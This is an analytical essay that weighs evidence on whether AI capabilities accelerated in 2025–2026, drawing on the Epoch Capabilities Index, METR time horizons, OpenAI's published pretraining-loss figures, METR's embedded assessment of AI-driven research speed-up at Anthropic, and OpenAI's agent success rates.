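A single test is a poor way to follow AI over several years, because models soon reach full marks and the score stops moving. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets round this with a method from exam design. Each model has an ability *θ*, each test has a difficulty *b* and a slope *a*, and the model's expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))). Many models have taken overlapping sets of tests, so a computer can estimate all these numbers together and put old and new models on one scale, even if no single test suits both. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) is at 130 on this scale and GPT-5 (2025) is at 150. (The model fixes the units, so five points at the top need not be the same amount of ability as five points at the bottom.)

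In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI checked four series for a change of pace: the index, METR's time horizons, a mathematics index, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight curves to the early part of each series, scored each curve on how well it predicted the next six months, then moved the cut-off forward and repeated the process. On three of the four series, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for "reasoning" models, which write out long working before they answer, and one for older models. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the older models.

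WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that Epoch AI suggests companies had not trained for. It also had only about a year of earlier data, which makes a break hard to detect. The other three series focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best. Because all three could reflect the same narrow improvement, their agreement provides less confirmation than three independent results would.

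The gain from GPT-4o to the reasoning model o3 is probably the closest thing in the public record to a single-step jump. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares the two OpenAI models and finds that their pretraining loss was about the same, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. One new method, reinforcement learning at large scale, produced much of this 22-point gain, which is bigger than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The two releases were still most of a year apart, and OpenAI released an intermediate reasoning model, o1, between them.

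Epoch AI could not determine what kind of acceleration this was. For any one series, several other upward-bending curves predicted about as well as the two lines, including a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a finite date. For a year or two, a one-time change to a faster steady pace can look the same as the start of a runaway process, although only the runaway process would keep accelerating.

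Splitting the index by company makes the one-time change more plausible. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), observes that the acceleration of 2024 happened at OpenAI and is not visible in Anthropic's models. Anthropic's trend steepened in late 2025. Each company's slope roughly doubled once and then stayed about constant. If the whole industry had sped up twice, the best models would now be improving four times as fast as they did originally, and they aren't. On this reading, reasoning methods sped up Anthropic's progress a year later than OpenAI's, whereas most commentators attribute the 2025 change to AI's help with research. The public index can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because either cause would make the trend steeper.

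### METR's time horizons

METR times skilled people on each task, or estimates how long they would take if it has no timings, and reports the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Its original chart, from March 2025, showed this length, called the time horizon, doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Newsroom America attributes a four-month doubling to that chart, but that figure is closer to what METR later reported for the period since 2023.

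METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) uses a suite of 228 tasks, up from 170. On the new suite, time horizons doubled every 196 days over the whole period, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. If each rate continued for a year, horizons would grow by factors of about 3.6, 7 and 17, so a forecast depends heavily on the trend's start date. The results also depend partly on the choice of tasks. The new suite lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which shortened the post-2023 doubling time from 165 days to 131.

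For a single-step jump, the gaps between one record-setting model and the next are more informative than the trend. These are the models that led in turn during 2025, among those METR re-measured:

| Model | Released | Horizon at 50% success | 95% interval | Multiple of the previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 | |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 | 2.0 |
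| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 | 1.5 |

No step in this table is much larger than a doubling. To reach tasks that take a person a month of full-time work, a single release would have to lengthen Opus 4.5's horizon about 31 times, or nearly five doublings. The intervals are wide, though, and neighbouring ones overlap heavily, so the size of any particular step is uncertain.

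Human completion times are most uncertain for long tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculated the results with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were much less stable. An error as large as the usual difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%. One untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make the measured times for those tasks too short and could change the doubling time as well.

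People can also be surprised by a regular trend. On 14 January 2026, a researcher who now works at METR published forecasts of what AI would do that year. A month later, the researcher wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the forecasts about software engineering already felt "much too conservative".

By November much of the test suite had become too easy for the models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's updated measurements of public models, with new tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones and more tasks with no single right answer. Newsroom America reports that some abilities continued to improve exponentially, while models did worse on work that requires judgment. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and in this round METR's staff found none of the models'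 evaluation designs useful.

This is the best published evidence that something substantial is still missing. But "none useful" is the type of all-or-nothing score that Schaeffer and colleagues warned about. A model whose designs were hopeless would get the same score as one whose designs each had a single fatal flaw. A graded score, such as the hours of repair each design needed, would show much more about how close the models are.

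### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, figures that companies usually keep private. They appear in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He argues that the many techniques used in AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one process, training a predictor on a vast amount of data, so the quality of the predictor is what to track. He acknowledged that the figures would help competitors, and published them to support a proposal that developers agree on limits based on loss.

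*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate log-perplexity from the probabilities a model gives to each token that actually comes next in a text it has not seen. Log-perplexity is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, so a model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would score zero. Raising e to the power of minus the score converts it to a typical probability, as in this table, which uses the OpenAI figures in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

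| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | First groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | "Further transformative capabilities" expected |

These small differences compound with each token. Over 100 tokens, a model at 0.76 assigns the correct text about three million times the probability that a model at 0.91 does.

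Two days later, METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which plots the 13 models' losses by release date and fits two straight lines that meet at a break. The losses were all measured on one fixed set of text from OpenAI's own code, held back from training. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The chart also shows an unreleased internal model, which the fit leaves out.

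A developer would need about five or six months at the faster rate, or about three years at the slower rate, to go from 0.76 to the range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities. The timeline therefore depends heavily on whether the break is real and whether it will last.

Hardware growth at the usual rate would not produce such a bend. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes how loss falls predictably along a power law as model size, data and computing power increase. A common form is *L* = *L*₀ + *A*·*C*^(−*α*), where *L* is the loss, *C* is computing power, *A* and *α* are constants, and *L*₀ is a floor that no model can get below. If *C* grows by the same factor every year, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks by the same percentage every year, so each year's fall is smaller than the last.

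To move down such a curve seven times as fast, assuming its floor is zero, a company would have to raise the annual growth factor of its effective computing power (hardware multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) to roughly the seventh power. Twofold annual growth would have to become about 128-fold. Either something extraordinary happened in 2026, or progress in the years before it was abnormally slow.

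### A backlog, or a faster pace?

The second possibility has good support. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong contributor gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman then described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as the combined result of two years of research. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and then used its accumulated computing power in a few quick, possibly overlapping training runs. The dates fit, since about five or six months separate Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra and outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three or four months. gw calls this the hypothesis to beat but does not insist that it is what happened.

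OpenAI's chart looks much as one would expect if this were true. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss, though they were released almost three years apart. In the "slow trend" before 2026, loss fell by 0.022 a year, or about 0.09 over four years. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 accounts for 0.08 of that, so the trend is mostly one early drop followed by a long flat stretch.

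He also observes that GPT-5.5 scores about the same as GPT-4.5, a larger model released in February 2025. So in the first months after the break, OpenAI was partly regaining a level it had already reached, though doing so with a smaller model was some progress. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to autumn 2026, the loss fell to 0.76, an average of about 0.04 a year, roughly twice the slow rate and a quarter of the fast one.

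If the decline comes from a backlog, it should slow to something like that long-run average once OpenAI has used the backlog up. If it comes from a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research, it should stay fast or get faster. The internal model continues the decline, which fits the feedback loop, but gw's overlapping training runs would also produce one more low point. Nine months of data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

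Even the less dramatic explanation affects how suddenly human-level AI could arrive, because a company that can store up two years of improvements and release them in half a year can have a sudden jump in its products even when research is steady. The developer's staff would have known about the backlog, but they might have been unsure how much the improvements would yield in combination, since nobody had trained a large model with all of them.

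### Could the measurement be at fault?

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI trends, worries that the shape of OpenAI's chart is an artefact. Mowshowitz, who reports this, doubts it but thinks it possible. One concern is that the chart may not correct for a change in OpenAI's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer on average, each is harder to predict, so an equally good model gets a higher loss per token. For instance, if the new tokens covered 10% more text, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 per token would become 1.00.

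An uncorrected tokenizer change of this kind would hide real progress made around 2024, making the flat stretch look flatter than it was and exaggerating the contrast with 2026. But it could not by itself create the large fall between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 unless OpenAI had changed tokenizers again in between. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the problem, and OpenAI could do this without revealing anything about how it builds its models.

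Another concern is that there is little test text, as OpenAI concedes. This is less of a problem than it may seem, because every model was tested on the same text, so an unusually easy or hard passage shifts all the scores in the same direction. A more serious problem is that the text contains code. Raschka mentions the amount of code in the training mix as one thing companies adjust to improve their models. A company that trained on more code would get a lower loss on code, whether or not its models had become better at anything else.

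In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied models whose parameters anyone can download, which lets outsiders compute the loss. His results were much the same whether he used code, web text or mixed pretraining data. This suggests that code is generally a reasonable stand-in for other data, though it can't rule out that OpenAI made a special effort on code.

Another company's record is a better check, and Anthropic published its loss curve on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presented the curve as a response in kind to Pachocki. METR then updated its analysis, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's. METR thinks this may be partly because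 OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. METR also now puts OpenAI's acceleration at between four and ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

The two companies used different texts, so we can compare the shapes of their results but not the levels directly. Anthropic, which had no long stall, shows the smaller break, as gw's account would predict. But both companies show some acceleration, and OpenAI's backlog can't explain Anthropic's. Pretraining probably did speed up in 2026, though by considerably less than a factor of seven compared with what a company without a stall would have managed.

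### Why the capability index did not bend

If OpenAI's models became so much better at prediction, one might expect their test results to bend upwards at the same time. They didn't. Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor a similar index of METR's own has a break at the corresponding point. (The late-2025 break that nostalgebraist describes is earlier and belongs to Anthropic.)

METR proposed an explanation in a 5 December research note by Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. Improvement in the second can raise test results while the loss hardly changes. The balance between the two has varied across OpenAI's models over time, and the indices don't limit how much a model writes, so they measure the combined effect. METR labels the note a possible explanation and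 says it has had less review than METR's reports.

The comparison of GPT-4o with o3 fits this well, as does Kaplan's observation, which Techkoll also reports, that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised capability scores but left the loss almost unchanged. Ivanov found that among open models with the same perplexity, capability scores still rose 52% as fast as the best open models' scores did (95% interval 35–75%), so roughly half of the progress was unrelated to better prediction. He is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' closed models.

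METR's explanation could be tested with a version of the index that makes every model answer immediately, without any intermediate reasoning. If the explanation is right, the trend for OpenAI's models on that version should bend in 2026. If the trend stays straight there too, the fall in loss on OpenAI's code probably did not improve general ability much.

The index may have risen in a straight line because one source of progress happened to speed up just as another slowed down, and that need not continue. A company that made fast progress from both at the same time could produce a much steeper rise than any in the record so far.

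### Leaping scores

Individual tests have moved far more abruptly than any of these series. The best model scored about 5% on FrontierMath's Tier 4, its set of research-level problems, when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. Astra's 97.6% came 14 months later, on a revised version, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

The formula behind the capability index shows that this implies little about a jump. If all the problems are equally hard and ability rises by the same amount every month, a model that starts at 5% and reaches 97.6% after 14 months would score as follows along the way.

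| Months after launch | Score if ability rises steadily |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 3 | 18% |
| 6 | 48% |
| 9 | 79% |
| 12 | 94% |
| 14 | 97.6% |

The score rises from 18% to 79% over six months in the middle, although nothing unusual happens to ability in that time. Real problems vary in difficulty, so the rise would be somewhat more gradual in practice. Someone who checked the score every three months would have had plenty of notice, even though the change would look like sudden mastery of a field to anyone who saw only the start and the end.

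ARC-AGI-3 scores are harder to explain this way. When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, people could solve all of its games and the leading models scored under 1%. The leading models still scored under 1% in May, and four months later Astra scored 62.7%. By the same formula, ability would have had to rise about three times as fast per month as in the FrontierMath example. The formula is unreliable near zero, because a few lucky moves can double a score of 0.2%, but the rise was still fast.

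Preserving Astra's hidden reasoning between moves, a change to the testing setup, raised its score to 99.9%. In the formula's units, that gain is slightly bigger than the difference between GPT-5.5 and Astra on the standard setup. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. A large gain can therefore come from changing what a model can retain, which costs far less than a new training run. It might also come months after the model is built, with no new model for outsiders to notice.

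The loss record did not help anyone foresee these results. Reacting to Pachocki's chart, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI could link 0.76 to groundbreaking mathematics only after a model at that level had done the mathematics. Its forecast for 0.68–0.70 is vague, since "transformative" could mean many different things. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists several problems that Pachocki himself names, including the measure's detachment from practical tests and its unknown floor. The floor affects estimates of how far along the models are. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 removes 16% of the avoidable loss if the floor is zero and 37% if it is 0.5.

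A developer could see a smooth loss curve and still not know that the next model would be the first to do some important kind of work. For human-level AI in the strict sense, the last missing abilities would have to appear within one model. The published record has several examples of one ability rising suddenly from near zero, but none of many unrelated abilities doing so together. A jump in one ability would be enough if only one or two were still missing.

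### Models the public never sees

Taken together, the published measurements count against a single-step jump from far below human level. The time horizons METR measures have grown in moderate steps, and even the introduction of reasoning models, the largest change of method in the period, took several releases to have its full effect. Like the history of past technologies, this evidence gets weaker as models approach human level. The tests also become too easy to measure further gains, and Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated in September. Once a model answers every question correctly, a better model gets the same score, so the test can't detect a jump beyond that point.

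Nearly all of the evidence also comes from models that companies chose to show. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers public models, and METR warns that it may measure some of them late or not at all because its capacity is limited. An unreleased model with a large jump in capability would not appear in such a series until its developer released it or published the results.

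Leaving out internal models can change how progress appears. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump, at a model called Mythos, with no other change in pace. Adding Anthropic's internal models to the same chart rules out that interpretation and shows a sustained acceleration.

OpenAI's loss data became public after a similar delay. Going by the models' release dates, the break occurred in February 2026, and the company's staff must have seen the lower losses before those releases. The public learned of the break about nine months later, on 22 November, because OpenAI chose to publish the data. People could use most of the models involved during those months, but the public capability index showed no sign of a change in pretraining.

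## What has been measured inside AI companies

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a small METR team worked at Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. The team saw data that outsiders normally get months late, if at all, and published its assessment on 5 November. Two weeks later, OpenAI published figures on how often its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps, finish research work without help. These results are the best available evidence of what was happening inside the companies that autumn.

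### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's team had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz quotes METR's fuller list, which includes measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, as well as Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly to analyse the data.

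*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR did not test the unreleased models or ask to. METR relied on Anthropic's own scores for those models. It dated each model by the day most Anthropic employees could start using it, so the dates track internal progress rather than product releases.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them. A well-specified task has clear instructions and a result that someone can grade, so the estimate leaves out much of what people do at work.

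The main evidence that METR could publish is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Measure | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 or 3 "not surprising") |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable ways of analysing it | 1.1–2.9 |
| AECI, with all developers' models included | 1.4 |

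The 95% interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes largely from changing an assumption about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. A value of 1.1 would mean that almost nothing changed.

METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, which would exaggerate the later rise and mean the true acceleration is smaller than 1.9. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case 1.9 would still be roughly right. METR's overall figure of two is close to the index's main result but well above 1.4, and METR based it partly on evidence it could not publish.

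### A jump at Mythos, or a faster pace?

Anthropic's record includes something a bit like a single-step jump, as opposed to an acceleration spread over a year. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, reports more than eight months of progress in two months. It suggests that Anthropic may have used more computing power than its trend would predict, since leaked information described Mythos as a new tier of model, larger than the company's Opus models. If so, later models might return to a slower pace.

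Data from Anthropic's internal models rule out a jump alone, but not a jump followed by faster progress. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and a steeper line after it, which also matched the data well. The new line was 1.63 times as steep as the old one, or 1.69 times if the change began ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview. On that reading, part of METR's 1.9-fold acceleration is a one-off gain from a bigger model, and the lasting acceleration is smaller.

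Even if the measurement is accurate, making eight months' progress in two months puts a company only about six months ahead of its earlier pace. The company would reach human-level AI through such a jump only if it were already within several months of it. Nobody has published internal data showing a larger jump.

Testers may have trouble recognising an abnormal advance. In June, METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities. With the help of a small amount of extra information from Anthropic, METR judged the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. If the tests are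 too easy to find a model's limits, outside evaluators have to rely mostly on the developer's own numbers to tell a normal advance from an abnormal one.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its safety case.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. It ruled out the other explanations it could, then made a judgement from the interviews and internal data. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought other factors had probably mattered a good deal when the acceleration began in late 2025, but that AI had since become the main cause.

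The researchers interviewed gave different explanations for the speed-up. One told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. dprkay found that two of the 11 researchers quoted in the assessment mentioned hiring, and that another preferred an explanation that appears only as a "redacted non-AI factor". Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up was due to AI.

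If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, its pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one. AI would then be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which matches the figure Lifland and colleagues used in their forecast. If AI accounted for only half of the increase, the same calculation would give 1.3.

The main rival explanation, from nostalgebraist, is that Anthropic got its gains from large-scale reinforcement learning about a year after OpenAI did. nostalgebraist adds that nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, because agents then weren't good enough to help much. A similar-looking speed-up at Anthropic a year later doesn't obviously need a different cause. METR's own finding that other factors were important in late 2025 gives this explanation some support.

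If AI's help with research is the cause instead, Anthropic's line should keep getting steeper. dprkay guesses that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently. That would fit this explanation, but the error bars are wide enough that it could be noise. METR saw internal measurements of reinforcement learning that might help settle the question, but outsiders have only the index.

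Some measures of activity inside Anthropic have risen far more than the index. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as many lines of code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026, a figure the company calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In informal Slack polls, staff voting with emoji estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

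Twelvefold faster work can be consistent with twofold faster progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) works out how much faster researchers would have to be to double the rate of progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Progress comes from both better software and more training compute. If software supplied between half and two-thirds of the earlier growth, and hardware keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. She widens this range to between two and three times to allow for uncertainty.

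Cotra also assumes that labour and computing power for experiments are equally important, so that research output grows with the square root of labour. Producing two to three times the output then takes four to nine times the labour. Ideas also get harder to find as research speeds up, which raises her estimate to about ten times the labour. She notes that this is surprisingly close to the staff's figure of 12. The agreement shouldn't count for much, because the staff's figure comes from an emoji poll and hers from a series of round-number assumptions.

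Her square-root assumption also sets *a* to 0.5 in the earlier model of the feedback loop. Unless labour grows more than proportionally as software improves, the loop would then accelerate without extra chips only if *r* were above 2. The less each extra unit of labour adds, the larger the labour speed-up must already be to explain what METR found, and the harder that speed-up is to sustain.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR nevertheless found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Davidson cited this finding against the worry about scale. METR had looked at internal evidence on possible bottlenecks and at Anthropic's forecasts, but Anthropic redacted the details, so outsiders can't see which bottlenecks METR considered or why it dismissed them. Some of the reasons METR gave publicly suggest that a bottleneck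 could exist. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers described "signs of life". If those parts stay manual while everything around them gets faster, they will take up a growing share of the total time.

### What OpenAI's agents finish on their own

OpenAI has published more of its own data, which come from real work instead of benchmarks. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often agents completed its researchers' tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

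These averages hide large differences between kinds of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of AI a day.

An earlier instalment, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), explains some of the method. An AI classifier read records of agents' work and judged whether the agents had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases with uncertain outcomes. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents produced.

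In the September figures, OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. This measures how long the agents ran, so an agent that runs for eight hours and achieves nothing adds a full workday. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described the figure as more than three days of "research output" for each human day, which presents a measure of activity as a measure of results.

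The success rates are more informative, but they depend on what researchers choose to delegate. As agents improve, people give them harder and vaguer tasks, which lowers the success rate, but people also learn which jobs agents are good at, which raises it. OpenAI found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks over time, so the increase from 23% to 46% may understate the improvement.

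### Naam's case against the benchmarks

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks these figures undermine the best-known forecasts. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of real task that agents complete 80% of the time with the length that forecasters get by converting capability-index scores into METR time horizons. For the models in question, the projected horizon is 33 times the real one inside OpenAI and 41 times the one inside Google. For the best model as of 1 September, the projection is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's real horizon of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about nine minutes.

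The OpenAI numbers allow a rough check. The horizons below assume that the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time a task doubles in length, and that tasks in the two groups last about 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied horizon at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
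| Implied horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Naam's estimate of 12 minutes is reasonable, since it is close to the 80% horizon for October. That horizon also barely changed in seven months, which fits his claim that real horizons are growing much more slowly than the forecasts assume. But the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 over the same period, doubling about every five months. That is not far from the 131-day doubling time METR measured on its own tasks since 2023.

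The two rows differ so much because success at OpenAI depends only weakly on length. Doubling the length of a task in October lowered the success rate from 46% to 35%, so many of the failures must have causes that affect short tasks too, such as missing context or unclear instructions. These failures make 80% success very hard to reach at any length, and longer horizons do little to fix them. (The 80% row also extrapolates well beyond the tasks in the data, so it is much less certain than the 50% row.)

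Comparing horizons at 50% success shrinks the gap considerably. If the 320-minute horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 had kept doubling every 131 days, the best model in October 2026 would have had a horizon of about 30 hours. That is still very large, about 14 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours, and Naam is right that benchmark horizons shouldn't be read as the length of real job an AI can do. But at five months per doubling, progress would close a fourteenfold gap in a little over a year and a half, so the gap implies a later arrival but not a remote one.

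Naam lists several objections from critics. One is that some real tasks are impossible, so even a perfect agent would fail them. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon on the rest would be about half an hour instead of 16 minutes, so impossible tasks could explain only a small part of the gap. It would help more to know how often a skilled person finishes the same tasks without asking anyone a question, because OpenAI's measure counts an agent as needing help whenever someone stepped in.

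Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam can't test this because Anthropic hasn't published comparable data. He calls that irresponsible for a company that says AI may soon double its rate of progress. METR found that AI could not yet do the most important parts of model training on its own, which suggests that Anthropic had no fully automated researcher in October either.

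METR and Naam can both be right, because METR mostly measured how fast models were improving, while Naam's figures concern how much real work they could do. An agent that needs help with more than half of its two-to-four-hour tasks is not at human level in AI research. The October figures are therefore good evidence against undisclosed human-level AI among the agents in ordinary use at OpenAI, but weak evidence about a new model that only a few people there had tried.

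### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and describe it in general terms. The redacted material included key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

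Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. It also admitted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions, which gives evaluators a reason to soften their criticism.

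Anthropic could also decline individual requests. Partway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached any conclusion. One member of METR's team had been discussing a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence supports a stronger case than the published index. He may be right, since the team settled on an estimate of about two even though the index gave only 1.4 with other developers' models included. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. A company would also want to hide a useful training technique from its rivals whether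 or not it proved that AI was accelerating research.

Anthropic's risk reports allow a more direct comparison between what the company knew and what it published. In a May review of the February report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low but found the evidence inadequate. According to METR, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one and had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

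By August, Anthropic was addressing that possibility. In the public version of its report, as Brinsa recounts, the company acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were no longer registering improvements. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

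Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold at 2, and the difference between 1.97 and 2 is negligible as a measurement. According to Cotra, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and when AI's automation of research is a plausible cause. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, though Cotra thinks it already had.

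Outsiders can't settle this from what Anthropic has published. The first condition depends on how fast progress was before AI began to help, and METR warns that Anthropic's earlier pace may have been unusually slow. The second depends on what caused the acceleration, and Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking AI caused most of it.

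## How long new models stay inside companies before release

Outside evaluators rarely get the access that METR had at Anthropic. Almost everyone else learns what a model can do when its developer announces or releases it, so public knowledge of AI lags by roughly the time new models spend inside the company.

### The case for releasing models in stages

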